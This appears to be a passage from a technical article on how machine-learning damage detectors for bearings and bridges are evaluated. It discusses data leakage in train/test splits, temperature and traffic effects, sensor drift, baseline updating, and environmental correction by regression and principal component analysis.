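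That controls for the time of year but not for the weather. One January can have much more frost than another, and KW51's frequencies respond most to temperature during frost. The baseline also covers less time than "January" suggests. Yan's 2,700 windows from the repaired bridge come from 90 five-minute records, or fifteen days at six records a day. Yan assigned whole records at random to training, calibration and testing, so no test record overlaps a training record, but the two may have been made only four hours apart. The false-alarm rate of 1.1% was therefore measured on the same fortnight that the detector learned from. There is also only one period before the repair and one after, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the repair from anything else that differed between them, such as the trains that ran.

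### Leakage, and why bearings are a better place to study it

The arch sensors are an example of data leakage, a flaw in how data are collected or split that lets a model score well without learning the task. Well-known medical examples include models that "predict" sepsis from the fact that a patient is already on antibiotics. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of at least 294 affected papers across 17 scientific fields.

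Their own subject is rolling bearings, the pairs of steel rings with balls or rollers between them that let a shaft turn. (These are different from the supports that engineers call bearings on a bridge.) Laboratories can damage many of them, mount each one in a test rig and record its vibration, so they can test a model on a bearing that was not in its training data. This is rarely possible with bridges.

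A typical recording lasts several seconds, and researchers cut it into segments of about a second, then assign each segment to the training or test set. If they split by segment, they shuffle all the segments together, so a test segment may come from one second after a training segment in the same recording. If they split by operating condition, they reserve, for example, all the recordings at one motor load for testing. The model is then tested on a load it has not seen, but the same physical bearings appear in both sets. If they split by bearing, all recordings of any one bearing go into the same set.

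Each bearing seems to have its own vibration signature, whatever its faults, and in most data sets each bearing has only one label. If bearing 7 has a cracked inner ring in every recording, for example, a model can get the diagnosis right by recognising bearing 7, without having learned anything about cracked inner rings.

Vieira and colleagues first show this in a simulation where they know the right answer. It has 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples from each. Every sample consists of 51 numbers, all with random noise of standard deviation 1. Three of the numbers indicate faults, averaging 1.5 for a faulty bearing and 0 for a healthy one. Each of the other 48 identifies one bearing and has a value of 8 in that bearing's samples.

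The name tags carry no information about faults in new bearings, so the best possible classifier averages the three fault numbers and compares the result with 0.75, the midpoint between the two group means. The average of three such numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, so the midpoint lies 0.75/0.577 ≈ 1.30 standard deviations from either mean. Because the averages are normally distributed, this classifier is correct for 90.30% of new bearings.

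The classifiers scored above the theoretical ceiling of 90.30% on fresh samples from the training bearings, which is possible only if they used signals that identify individual bearings. They scored lower on new bearings.

### Changing only the test set

Earlier studies reported that accuracy on bearing data drops from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% under stricter splits. But splitting by bearing also removes some bearings from the training set, so the model learns from fewer examples of each fault. The drop might therefore have come from poorer training rather than from removing the leakage.

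Vieira and colleagues avoided it by training a model once and then testing it on different sets of recordings. They used a small convolutional neural network, which learns short patterns in a signal, with fixed, untuned settings. The data came from public collections by the University of Ottawa, Paderborn University and Case Western Reserve University. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the fault types, for the network that used the raw vibration signal.

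| Source of the test recordings | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 0.873 | 0.543 | 0.632 |
| Training bearings under another operating condition | – | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| Training bearings, repeat of the same measurement | – | 0.986 | – |
| Final part of the training recordings | 0.999 | 0.986 | 1.000 |

On the Paderborn data, the same network scores nearly perfectly on one test and barely better than guessing on another. The second row is the most useful for judging published work because it splits the data by operating condition, which many researchers regard as rigorous. This split raised the Paderborn result from 0.543 to 0.869. On the Case Western data, it was as lenient as testing on the rest of the training recordings. The network had trained on only three Case Western recordings, one for each type of fault, and it recognised those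 three bearings at every other motor load.

Part of the drop to 0.632 may reflect a change in fault size. Each faulty bearing in the Case Western data has only one size of fault, so a new bearing also means a new fault size. Still, the internal features of one trained network support the leakage explanation. The researchers identified the features that most influenced each diagnosis. These features took similar values for the same bearing at all four loads, but inconsistent values for other bearings with the same inner-ring or outer-ring fault. The features for damaged balls were more consistent across bearings, but they also responded to other kinds of fault.

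At Ottawa the leak was much smaller. When the researchers replaced the severe-fault recordings in the test set with severe-fault recordings of the training bearings, the AUC rose only from 0.873 to 0.902. One likely reason is that Ottawa recorded every bearing when it was healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged, so recognising the bearing does not reveal its condition. According to a footnote in the paper, a test can even become harder when a bearing the model saw in training appears with a different label.

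Leakage also made it harder to choose the right input. On new Paderborn bearings, the network scored 0.770 with the envelope spectrum, which shows how often the high-frequency vibration rises and falls in strength, and 0.543 with the raw signal. In the test on repeat measurements, the scores were 1.000 and 0.986, so an engineer who relied on that test would have had little reason to prefer the envelope spectrum.

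Having the same units in the training and test sets does not always matter so much. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a survey of 2,047 data sets, finds random splits adequate for typical benchmark data with no time order. In one data set on advertising clicks, letting the same advertisement appear in both sets raised the AUC by only 0.01. Leakage is severe for bearings because each bearing has a strong signature and its label rarely changes.

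### How common the flaw is

To see what researchers currently do, Vieira and colleagues searched one leading journal, *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing*, for 2025 papers on bearing faults. They drew ten suitable papers at random from the results and added eight from elsewhere. Of these 18 papers, eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. None split by bearing.

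Seventeen of the 18 papers reported results of 97% or more, and five reported 100%. The lowest result, "over 94%", came from the paper that did not describe its split. Eighteen papers are a small sample, and the last eight were not chosen at random, but the result agrees with earlier surveys. One survey found a flawed design in 40 of 41 papers that used the Case Western data, and another found rigorous splits in only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024.

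A few studies of the Paderborn data, however, appear to have split strictly by bearing and still did very well, including the paper that introduced the data, which reported 98.3% accuracy. Vieira and colleagues followed the published instructions and could not reproduce these results. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, their own figure of 0.543 is better treated as one untuned network's result than as the limit of what the data allow. With tuning and the envelope spectrum, they reached 0.796.

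### Why the more flexible model can be the worse one

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training data, whether the features it uses reflect a bearing's faults or its identity. In the simulation, a name tag stands out from the noise by 8 standard deviations and a fault number by only 1.5, so for any one bearing the name tag is a much easier way to get the right label. The number of name tags a model can use limits how far it can rely on them.

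Vieira and colleagues compared two classifiers, logistic regression and a decision tree. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of all 51 numbers, so it can give a positive weight to the name tag of every faulty training bearing and a negative weight to that of every healthy one. The decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each to one number. The researchers limited it to three tests in a row, so it can pick out about three bearings by their name tags. With more training bearings than that, it reduces its errors further by testing the fault numbers.

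Logistic regression looked better in the leaked test, but the tree was better on new bearings once there were four or more bearings in training. For a new bearing, all the name tags that logistic regression relies on contain only noise, which the weights add to the sum. The new bearing's own name tag has the value 8, which never occurred in that position during training, and the model multiplies it by a small weight that is there by chance.

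An engineer who uses a leaked test to choose between models will therefore tend to choose the one that memorises best. Vieira and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the enthusiasm for deep learning in their field. In their own tests on new bearings, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored higher than the best neural network on the Case Western data (0.851 against 0.745) and on a fourth collection from Hanoi (0.805 against 0.769). The network scored higher on the Ottawa data (0.931 against 0.856) and the Paderborn data (0.796 against 0.698). Flexibility is not harmful in itself, but only a test on new units can show whether it helps.

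The same thing happens outside vibration data. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) compares models that detect attacks on power networks. The model that made the most use of the order of events had the highest score, 0.99, when the researchers shuffled the data before splitting them into training and test sets. Its score also fell the most, by 0.12, when they trained the models on earlier data and tested them on later data.

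### More recordings or more bearings

If a model performs badly on new bearings, the obvious response is to collect more data. Whether this works depends on where the data come from. Suppose the goal is to estimate the typical value of some feature in bearings with a cracked inner ring, from B bearings with n recordings each. The variance of the estimate (its expected squared error) is

σ_b²/B + σ_w²/(B·n)

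where σ_b is the standard deviation between bearings and σ_w the standard deviation between recordings of one bearing. More recordings shrink only the second term. If both standard deviations are 1, five bearings with ten recordings each give 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. A hundred times as many recordings of the same five bearings bring this down only to about 0.20. Five more bearings, with ten recordings each, halve it to 0.11.

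Vieira and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks, which do more than estimate an average. On the Ottawa data, they trained on one, two, three or four bearings for each type of fault. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, they adjusted the number of passes through the data so that every network processed about the same number of samples. For example, 36 recordings used 600 times and 24 recordings used 900 times both give 21,600 samples. The AUC on new bearings rose with the number of bearings in training, both on the Ottawa data and on the other three collections.

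A comparison of two collections also suggests that networks can learn to recognise individual bearings instead of faults. The best network scored 0.796 on the Paderborn data and 0.931 on the Ottawa data, although the Paderborn training sets contained 880 recordings and the Ottawa ones only 36. The number of physical bearings in training was almost the same, 11 for Paderborn and 12 for Ottawa. But each Ottawa bearing appeared in three states of health and each Paderborn bearing in only one, so a network could not reduce its errors much on the Ottawa data by recognising bearings. The collections also differ in other ways. For example, the Paderborn faults developed naturally in long-running tests, which may make them harder to diagnose.

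The test set has the same limitation. In the Ottawa experiments, up to 240 test segments came from only 24 recordings, and segments from one recording received nearly the same score. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026), a study of models that identify drones by their radio signals, gives the general rule that trust in a result depends on the number of independent recordings, not the number of segments.

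### What this implies for bridges

Nobody appears to have published the fixed-model experiment on bridge data, so the evidence from bearings has to substitute for it. Maintenance crews replace bearings, and a monitor that works only on the bearings it learned from is useless after the first replacement. A bridge monitor, however, normally stays on one bridge for years, so learning that bridge's peculiarities does no harm. The weather, the traffic and the sensors change instead. The closest equivalent of a new bearing is therefore probably a new period of time, and minutes from the same afternoon are equivalent to segments from the same recording.

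Pipelines are closer to this situation, because the structure stays the same while the conditions vary. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a model from the team's own research programme that detects leaks in a six-metre test pipe carrying air and water. The data contain three 30-second pressure recordings for each of fifteen combinations of air and water speed, one with no leak, one with a single leak and one with two. The original study trained on the earlier part of each recording and tested on the later part. Repeating this gave an accuracy of 93.3%. When Suleiman and colleagues instead held out one combination of speeds at a time for testing, accuracy fell to 59.1% and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.0% to 34.1%.

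The stricter version changed the split and also removed the air and water speeds from the model's inputs. Changing the split alone reduced accuracy to 62.6%, which accounts for about 31 of the 34 points lost. Removing the two inputs accounts for the rest. The original test still measures whether the model works at speeds it has been trained on, but an operator who never runs the pipe at exactly the same speeds again would get the lower accuracy.

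Bridge data adds a further complication because the labels often depend on the date. KW51 is labelled "deficient" before May 2019 and "repaired" after September. In *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when labels depend on time, using a NASA recording of bearings that ran until one failed. Nobody had measured when the damage began, so they divided the run into three classes by time, covering the first 55%, the next 25% and the last 20%. They then cut the data into overlapping windows of 30 rows, each sharing 29 rows with its neighbour.

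Their network reached 99.90% accuracy when they shuffled the windows at random between the training and test sets. When they first cut the run into 44 blocks and kept each block entirely in one set, the same network scored 30.00%, about what guessing among three classes would give. The 30.00% is unreliable, since accuracy ranged from 20% to 60% between training runs and was measured on 84 test windows. The 99.90% is less trustworthy still, because a network can reach it by matching each test window to its neighbours in time. A bridge researcher who shuffles windows from before and after a repair takes the same risk.

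A different kind of leak can arise when the damaged data are simulated. *Damage identification for bridges using machine learning* (Qiu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) used measurements from KW51 to represent the intact bridge and a finite element model to simulate damage in its arches. The model's natural frequencies differed from the measured ones by 7% on average. For the first vertical mode of the whole bridge, the model gave 2.07 Hz and the measurements 2.43 Hz, a gap of 15%. The real repair changed no tracked frequency by more than 2.7%. A classifier trained on such data could do very well by distinguishing simulation from measurement.

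Qiu and colleagues report high accuracy, and they added artificial noise to make the simulated data more realistic. They also assume that damage is the main cause of large changes in the frequencies and leave out variation in load. It is unclear whether their classifiers used the modelling error, but this could easily be checked by simulating the undamaged bridge and seeing whether the classifiers flag it. Splitting the data more carefully would not solve this problem. Vieira and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for bearings, in which all the faulty recordings contain interference that is absent from the healthy ones. Even a strict split by bearing does not remove that interference.

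The closest thing to a direct test on a bridge used the Old ADA Bridge, a steel truss in Japan that researchers deliberately damaged and then drove a vehicle across at several speeds. Huang, Qin and Liang (2025), in *Bridge Structural Damage Identification Using Causal-Invariant Spatio-Temporal Representation Learning*, trained models on crossings at 30 and 40 km/h and tested them at 50 km/h. The accuracy of a fairly standard neural network fell from 0.842 in the ordinary test to 0.711 at the new speed. A more elaborate network's accuracy fell from 0.950 to 0.892, and that of a third, which they designed to ignore features that vary with speed, fell from 0.964 to 0.936.

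They attribute the losses to spurious correlations between speed and damage. That may be right, but a model can also fail at a new speed because the signals are unfamiliar, even if speed and damage were unrelated in its training data. The more elaborate networks also lost less accuracy than the simple one, the opposite of what happened in the bearing simulation. The experiment does show that an extra 10 km/h lowered the accuracy of all three networks.

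## What happens when conditions leave the training range?

A model can fail in unfamiliar conditions even if its training data contained no misleading link between those conditions and damage, because the relation it learned may hold across the whole baseline but not just outside it.

### An invented bridge modelled on warm days only

Suppose a healthy bridge has a natural frequency of 3.00 Hz at 0 °C. The frequency falls by 0.01 Hz for each degree of warming above 0 °C and rises by 0.03 Hz for each degree of cooling below 0 °C, where the asphalt stiffens. An engineer fits a straight line to readings from 200 days between 5 and 25 °C and gets the correct slope for that range, −0.01 Hz per degree. The readings scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.03 Hz, so the engineer sets the alarm limit at three standard deviations, or 0.09 Hz, above or below the line. A certain kind of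 damage lowers the frequency by 0.15 Hz at any temperature.

| Temperature | Prediction | Healthy bridge | Damaged bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 2.80 Hz | 2.80 Hz, passes | 2.65 Hz, flagged |
| −2 °C | 3.02 Hz | 3.06 Hz, passes | 2.91 Hz, flagged |
| −10 °C | 3.10 Hz | 3.30 Hz, flagged | 3.15 Hz, passes |
| −15 °C | 3.15 Hz | 3.45 Hz, flagged | 3.30 Hz, flagged |

At −10 °C the healthy bridge is 0.20 Hz above the prediction and raises an alarm, while the damaged bridge is 0.05 Hz above it and passes. Ignoring scatter, the monitor misclassifies both the healthy and the damaged bridge at every temperature between −4.5 and −12 °C. The engineer could stop the false alarms by flagging only low readings, since damage lowers frequencies, but the damaged bridge would then pass on every day colder than −3 °C.

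The standard margin of error for a fitted line gives no warning of this. The standard deviation of a new reading around the prediction is

s√(1 + 1/n + (T − T̄)²/S)

where s is the scatter, n the number of days, T̄ their average temperature and S the sum of their squared distances from that average. With 200 days spread evenly from 5 to 25 °C, it is 0.030 Hz at 15 °C and 0.031 Hz at −10 °C. The formula allows for error in the slope but assumes that the line stays straight.

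The scatter can change too. On KW51, Neumann and colleagues found that the natural frequencies vary much more in the cold, so standard methods raise many false alarms. If the scatter on the invented bridge doubled to 0.06 Hz in frost, a limit of 0.09 Hz would flag about 13% of healthy readings even if the average were predicted perfectly.

### Weather outside the baseline

On the invented bridge, only the inputs have changed, so readings from a few cold nights would correct the model. On real bridges, several weather variables matter, and a baseline can cover the full range of each variable but miss some combinations of them.

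This may have happened on the Vahrendorfer Stadtweg bridge in Hamburg, where Neumann and colleagues used humidity and the temperatures of the structure and the asphalt to predict the readings of six strain gauges, sensors that measure how much a material stretches. The training data ran from July 2023 to the start of February 2024 and covered −3 to 28 °C. Three weeks later, the team put sandbags on the deck as an artificial change for the monitor to detect.

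The study compared a model that adds up a separate effect for each input with one that lets the effect of each input depend on the others. Each model's alarm limit was set so that 0.1% of its training scores exceeded it. The three weeks before the sandbags were put in place contain about 3,000 ten-minute readings, so about three should have exceeded each limit. The simpler model gave 13 false alarms and the more flexible one gave 65. The flexible model also flagged fewer readings than the simpler one once the sandbags were in place.

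Neumann and colleagues suggest that those weeks brought combinations of temperature and humidity that were rare or absent in the training data. The simpler model can estimate the effect of each variable separately from all the days, then add the two effects for a pairing that never occurred, whereas the flexible model needs examples of the pairing itself. The simpler model keeps this advantage only as long as the effects add up. If it had to predict frost from warm days, it would be no better than the straight line in the worked example.

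A low false-alarm rate in one season is weak evidence that the rate will stay low in the next. Yan reports a specificity of 99.44% on the Chillon viaduct, a healthy concrete bridge in Switzerland, at temperatures from 7 to 26 °C. Yan drew the training, calibration and test records at random from the same spring, so the test does not cover frost or a summer heat wave. The review by Zhang and Liang describes both false alarms and missed damage when engineers train a model at one reference temperature and use it at others.

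Cooler air may have hidden damage to the Interstate 40 bridge. Ghannadi and Kourehli (2025), in *Australia Is Becoming Hotter*, attribute the rise in the bridge's frequencies after the first cuts to cooler air. Their claim is more definite than the evidence allows, because the investigators tested the cut bridge at a time of day that is usually warmer. Cooler air would explain the rise only if the weather had changed between the tests.

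Climate change shifts a monitoring system's inputs slowly. *Over 25-year monitoring of the Tsing Ma suspension bridge in Hong Kong* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the highest deck temperature of the year rose by 0.51 °C per decade between 1997 and 2022. The bridge's vertical vibration frequencies fall by 0.017% per degree, so a decade of this warming lowers them by less than 0.01%, which is far too little to matter to a damage detector.

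Other bridges respond more strongly. In *Does Climate Change Impact Long-Term Damage Detection in Bridges?*, Figueiredo, Peres and colleagues (2023) ask whether a single year of data from the Z24 bridge would become outdated in the climates projected for around 2035, 2060 and 2085. The Z24 responded most to temperature during frost, so the greater risk there may be a rare cold winter after a baseline recorded in a mild one.

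Extreme heat could also change the relation between temperature and a bridge's response. A call for papers from Lusófona University warns that heat waves can put extra stress on bridges and make bearings and expansion joints work badly. A jammed joint restrains the deck, so a model trained on freely moving joints would then be wrong even at temperatures within its training range. It is debatable whether the owner should treat a jammed joint as an effect of the weather or as damage.

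### Traffic during and after the lockdowns

In 2020, lockdowns removed much of the traffic from bridges that engineers were already monitoring. Suppose that a bridge deck is 10 °C warmer at midday than at night, which lowers one of the bridge's natural frequencies by 0.10 Hz, and that daytime traffic lowers it by another 0.03 Hz. A model whose only input is temperature learns a slope of −0.013 Hz per degree from these daily cycles. If a lockdown empties the road, the midday frequency is 0.03 Hz above the model's prediction, even at a temperature within the training range, because the relation between temperature and frequency has changed. If the model also used the amount of traffic, the relation between its inputs and the frequency would be the same as before, but its training data would not include a warm deck with an empty road.

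How much traffic affects a bridge's natural frequencies depends on the bridge. *Investigation of the Natural Frequency Change of the Suspension Bridge* reports that frequencies fall as vibration grows stronger, and that vibration from traffic matters more than vibration from wind. By contrast, *Structural Health Monitoring of a Prestressed Concrete Bridge*, which draws on 14 years of measurements, found no clear effect of traffic density.

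Traffic on the Tsing Ma Bridge halved in 2020, from about 99,000 vehicles a day the year before. Zhang and colleagues found that the bridge's first four vertical frequencies were almost unchanged between 2004 and 2022. To keep temperature and traffic out of the comparison, they used only recordings made between two and four in the morning, from March to May, with the deck at 23 to 24 °C. The result therefore cannot show how the lockdown affected daytime readings.

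*Quantification of influence of monitoring duration on measured traffic action effects* (2022) compares data from before and after Switzerland's lockdown began, using seven strain gauges on a 195 m road viaduct. The largest daily strains hardly changed, which suggests that the heaviest trucks kept running. The researchers also calculated apparent fatigue damage, a tally of strain cycles that weights large cycles much more heavily than small ones. After March 2020, the tally was similar at three gauges, much smaller at three others, and more than ten times as large at the seventh. The researchers found no valid explanation for the seventh gauge, and they conclude that the lockdown had no significant influence on the data, which seems too strong given those differences. At the strain levels on this bridge, the tally grows with the seventh power of strain, so strains about 40% larger would raise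 it tenfold. A fault in the gauge, a local change in the slab or a change in where the trucks drove could each cause such an increase.

Before the lockdown, two gauges on the same viaduct had recorded an unusually large amount of fatigue damage on a few autumn days. The road's owner explained that trucks had been carrying heavy loads of aggregate to a construction site nearby. The researchers learned from the owner, not from the strain data, that the traffic loads had changed and the bridge had not.

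A bridge can also start to move in a new way after a closure. *Research on dynamic behavior and traffic management decision-making of suspension bridge* (2021) describes two large suspension bridges in China that began to vibrate strongly soon after reopening from months-long COVID-19 closures. The cause was vortex-induced vibration, in which wind sheds eddies from the deck at a rate close to one of the bridge's natural frequencies. Both bridges closed again for safety. A monitor whose baseline came from ordinary traffic would probably have raised an alarm, and the owner would have wanted one even if nothing had broken.

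### Repairs and sensors

A repair usually changes the relation itself. Neumann and colleagues trained their models on data from the KW51 bridge before its repair, and most of the models reliably flagged the repaired bridge. Those alarms are correct, but they would mask any warning of new damage until engineers recorded a new baseline.

A structure may be damaged before its monitoring system has recorded a full year of baseline data. The Yonghe Bridge in Tianjin reopened after repairs in 2007 and got its monitoring system at the end of that year. Ghannadi and Kourehli report that inspectors found damage in several places in August 2008, so a baseline covering the first full year would have included data from the damaged bridge.

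Sensors can change while the bridge stays the same. The Tsing Ma system has 283 sensors, designed to run for an average of 15 to 20 years between failures. By 2022, 11 of its 115 thermometers and 4 of its 14 satellite positioning stations no longer worked properly. Engineers had replaced or repaired other sensors, doubled the sampling rate of the strain gauges and switched data transmission from cable to wireless. On the Swiss road viaduct, one strain gauge failed soon after installation and another did not work for about half of the monitoring period.

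The effect of a fault depends on the sensor. An accelerometer that loses sensitivity makes all vibration look weaker but leaves the measured natural frequencies unchanged. If the clock that times the measurements runs 1% fast or slow, every measured frequency is off by about 1%, which is more than some real damage causes. On the invented bridge, a thermometer that drifts by 3 °C shifts the predicted frequency by 0.03 Hz, a third of the alarm limit.

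The simplest safeguard is a second sensor that measures the same thing. At Tsing Ma, the satellite stations and an older system of liquid-level sensors agree closely on how far the middle of the span moves up and down. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the level sensors out of future systems, partly because their liquid can evaporate. That would save money but remove the check on the satellite stations, which had the worst problems of any sensor type on the bridge.

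Software can correct some sensor drift by matching new data to old. *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (Ali, Bocharnikov and colleagues, 2026) tests this on simulated particle detectors whose cells lose sensitivity with age. The method searches for one correction factor per cell that makes the new data as a whole resemble the reference data, and the factors it found correlated with the true ones. It works because the particles do not change. A bridge may have changed, and a correction that is flexible enough would then remove signs of damage from the data along with the drift. Using one factor per accelerometer would be fairly safe because scaling a signal does not change its frequencies, but it could still hide damage that makes one part of the bridge vibrate more strongly.

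### How long the baseline has to be

The Swiss study also examined how much data a monitor needs. The researchers shuffled several years of data from two viaducts into 100 simulated one-year campaigns, keeping each day in its season and on its day of the week, and started them on four different dates. For each day of a campaign, they estimated the largest strain expected in 75 years. They judged the record long enough when the estimate and its uncertainty stopped changing. For most gauges this took less than 100 days, and they recommend 100 days as the minimum for capturing traffic.

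Temperature changes broke this rule. On the road viaduct, estimates from campaigns that began in January seemed to settle within days, then rose again around day 80 as warmer weather softened the asphalt. Estimates from one gauge did not settle until about day 250. A model can therefore look finished after a stable winter even though its training data don't include the conditions that will change its predictions. The researchers suggest doing short campaigns in summer, when strains are highest. This makes sense for estimating fatigue, but for novelty detection it would produce the warm-weather model of the worked example. Earlier studies they cite recommend a full year for massive concrete bridges, which also seems a sensible minimum for a damage detector, though a year includes only one winter.

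### Updating the baseline

An owner who never updates the baseline will eventually get false alarms from ordinary ageing and new conditions, but scheduled updates can lead the model to treat slow damage as normal.

Suppose damage lowers a frequency by 0.02 Hz a year and the alarm limit is again 0.09 Hz. With a fixed baseline, the average reading crosses the limit after four and a half years. Now suppose the engineer replaces the baseline each 1 January with the previous year's average, corrected for temperature. That average describes the bridge in the middle of that year, so during the following year the readings are only 0.01 to 0.03 Hz below it. The alarm never goes off, although after ten years the frequency has fallen by 0.20 Hz. With this schedule, the average reading can reach the limit only if the frequency falls by at least 0.06 Hz a year.

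Yan's design updates the alarm threshold on a schedule to follow slow changes in the environment, but Yan did not test these updates. The design also retrains the models periodically, installs each new version on a tenth of the bridges first, and withdraws it if its performance gets worse. A retrained model that has learned to treat damage as normal may well raise fewer alarms than its predecessor, so an owner who judges the new version by its false alarms could mistake this for an improvement.

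Keeping the old baselines and comparing them can reveal slow changes, though not their cause. In the example, the baselines for the first and sixth years differ by 0.10 Hz, which exceeds the limit. The Tsing Ma analysis makes this kind of comparison over 18 years and finds a decline of about 0.005% a year. The 14-year study of a concrete bridge found that two frequencies, near 3.4 and 8.9 Hz, were slightly lower in 2013 than in 2001, a change that a yearly refresh could have absorbed unnoticed.

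Another option is to add data to the baseline only after somebody has inspected the bridge. Hughes, Bull and colleagues (2022), in *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support*, calculate when an inspection is worth its price. Suppose a repair costs 30 units, leaving damage alone costs 100, and the model gives a 20% chance of damage. Doing nothing then costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average, less than a repair. An owner who knew the true condition would repair only a damaged bridge, at an average cost of 0.2 × 30 = 6. Knowing the condition is therefore worth 20 − 6 = 14, so the owner should inspect if an inspection costs less than 14. The model then trains on the engineer's finding as a label.

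This removes the need to assume that recent data are healthy, but it has two weaknesses. First, the inspected readings come mostly from doubtful or costly situations, so the training data no longer represent ordinary operation. Hughes and colleagues found that this eventually made decisions worse. In tests that included data from the Z24, they got much more robust results from classifiers that learn only the boundaries between conditions, not the full distribution of readings in each. These classifiers could also reduce the number of inspections. Second, the calculation relies on the model's own probabilities. If the model gives a 1% chance of damage, knowing the condition is worth only 0.7 units, so nobody inspects. This could happen with the damaged bridge in the worked example, because its reading at −7.5 °C lies exactly on the predicted line.

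### Warnings that the input is out of range

A monitor can at least report that conditions are unfamiliar. The simplest check is whether the temperature is within the baseline range. A better one measures how far the current combination of all inputs is from the nearest days in the baseline. That could catch a warm, empty bridge during a lockdown, which separate checks on temperature and traffic would miss.

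Such a warning applies to passes as well as alarms. At −10 °C, the monitor passes the invented bridge in its damaged state, and only a temperature check would give the engineer a reason to disregard the result. But if the owner suppresses all decisions in unfamiliar conditions, the monitor gives no assessment during severe frost and storms, when the owner may most want to know the bridge's condition.

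The damage score cannot replace a check on the inputs, because unfamiliar conditions raise it too. Yan also trained a large neural network to fill in spectra from KW51 after hiding 80% of each one. Scored in the same way, by its errors on the hidden parts, it reached an AUC of 0.905. When Yan gave it complete spectra, which it had never received in training, its errors were about seven times as large as in training, even on the repaired bridge it had learned from, and the AUC fell to 0.401. The errors reflected the unfamiliar input rather than changes in the bridge. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in industrial machines, where a new operating condition can produce errors indistinguishable from those of a fault. Its method reduces the problem by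 predicting each type of sensor's readings from the others and letting the alarm limit adapt during use. This improved detection most in the hardest conditions, but an adaptive limit needs some protection against adapting to a slow fault.

Suppose the monitor on the invented bridge records 3.15 Hz at −10 °C. The bridge could be damaged, with a true slope in frost of −0.03 Hz per degree, or healthy, with a slope of −0.015. Both explanations fit every warm day in the baseline equally well, so more computation on the existing data cannot show which is right. The size of the change does not settle the question either. *Bridge Vibrations as Persistent Seismic Sources for Time-lapse Imaging of River Corridors* (2026) notes that traffic and temperature usually move frequencies by a few per cent at most, and that larger shifts may indicate structural change. But some healthy bridges vary by more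 than that, and serious damage can cause smaller shifts, as on the Z24.

The engineer needs new information, such as an inspection or measurements from a cold night when somebody knows the bridge is sound. Sometimes waiting is enough. Once the example bridge is back at 20 °C, its frequency will be on the line if it is healthy and 0.15 Hz below it if it is damaged. In a long winter, the return to 20 °C could take months, and the engineer would have to decide in the meantime whether to keep the bridge open.

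## Can temperature and traffic effects be removed without hiding damage?

Even when a baseline covers frost, summer and heavy traffic, these conditions still change the readings, often by more than damage would. The engineer therefore has to remove their effects before comparing a new reading with old ones, but every method for doing this may also remove some of the effect of damage.

### Subtracting what the weather predicts

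The most direct method is regression. The engineer records the natural frequencies x together with the conditions z, such as temperature, humidity or traffic. From the baseline, the engineer fits a function m(z) that predicts the average frequencies in given conditions. It can be a straight line, a curve or a neural network. The monitor then tracks the residual, which is what the prediction leaves over:

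r = x − m(z)

If a model predicts a frequency only from conditions such as temperature and traffic, subtracting its prediction from the measured frequency leaves the effect of damage unchanged. If a crack lowers the frequency by 0.05 Hz, the residual also falls by 0.05 Hz.

Regression can still hide damage that developed during the baseline period. If a crack grows as spring warms the bridge, the fitted model includes the crack's effect in the normal effect of warm weather. The invented bridge that was healthy in winter and cracked in summer has the same confound.

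The method also needs a measurement of every condition that matters. Few owners weigh their traffic, and at the Tamar Bridge the researchers had to reconstruct it from toll records. Even a well-measured condition leaves much of the variation unexplained. *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* reports that a curve fitted to temperature on KW51 accounted for about 80% of the variance in one vertical bending mode. The standard deviation of the remainder is √0.2, or about 45%, of the original, and the effect of damage has to be distinguishable from that remaining variation.

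### Dropping the directions of largest variation

Principal component analysis needs no thermometer. Treat the frequencies in one reading as the coordinates of a point, so that a year of healthy readings forms a cloud of points. If temperature moves all the frequencies together, the cloud is long and thin, and its long axis is the direction in which temperature moves the readings. The engineer calculates the average μ and the covariance matrix of the cloud. The eigenvectors of that matrix give the directions of the cloud's axes, from longest to shortest. With u₁ as a vector of length one along the longest axis, the corrected reading is

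r = (x − μ) − u₁u₁ᵀ(x − μ)

The last term is the reading's movement along the long axis, so r keeps only the movement across it.

The method uses only the frequencies, so it can also remove the effects of traffic, humidity or anything else that changes them strongly. But the calculation doesn't identify any axis as temperature, and the engineer has to decide how many axes to drop. Soo Lon Wah and colleagues regard this choice as the main difficulty, because dropping too few leaves weather effects in the data and dropping too many also removes the effects of damage.

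### How much of the damage is left

Suppose damage moves a reading by a distance D, at an angle θ to the environmental direction. Removing the environmental direction deletes the part of the movement along it, D cos θ, and leaves the part across it, D sin θ. The remaining share of the damage signal is sin θ, which is 100% at 90°, 50% at 30°, about 17% at 10°, and zero at 0°.

Suppose warm weather lowers a bridge's two measured frequencies by equal percentages, and a correction removes any change in that direction. If a crack lowers them by 1.0% and 0.27%, the change is at 30° to the temperature direction. Its total size is 1.04%, and 0.52% remains after the correction. A crack that lowers them by 1.0% and 0.7% causes a larger change of 1.22%, but the angle is only 10°, so only 0.21% remains. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.1%, the remainder is about five standard deviations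 for the first crack and about two for the second.

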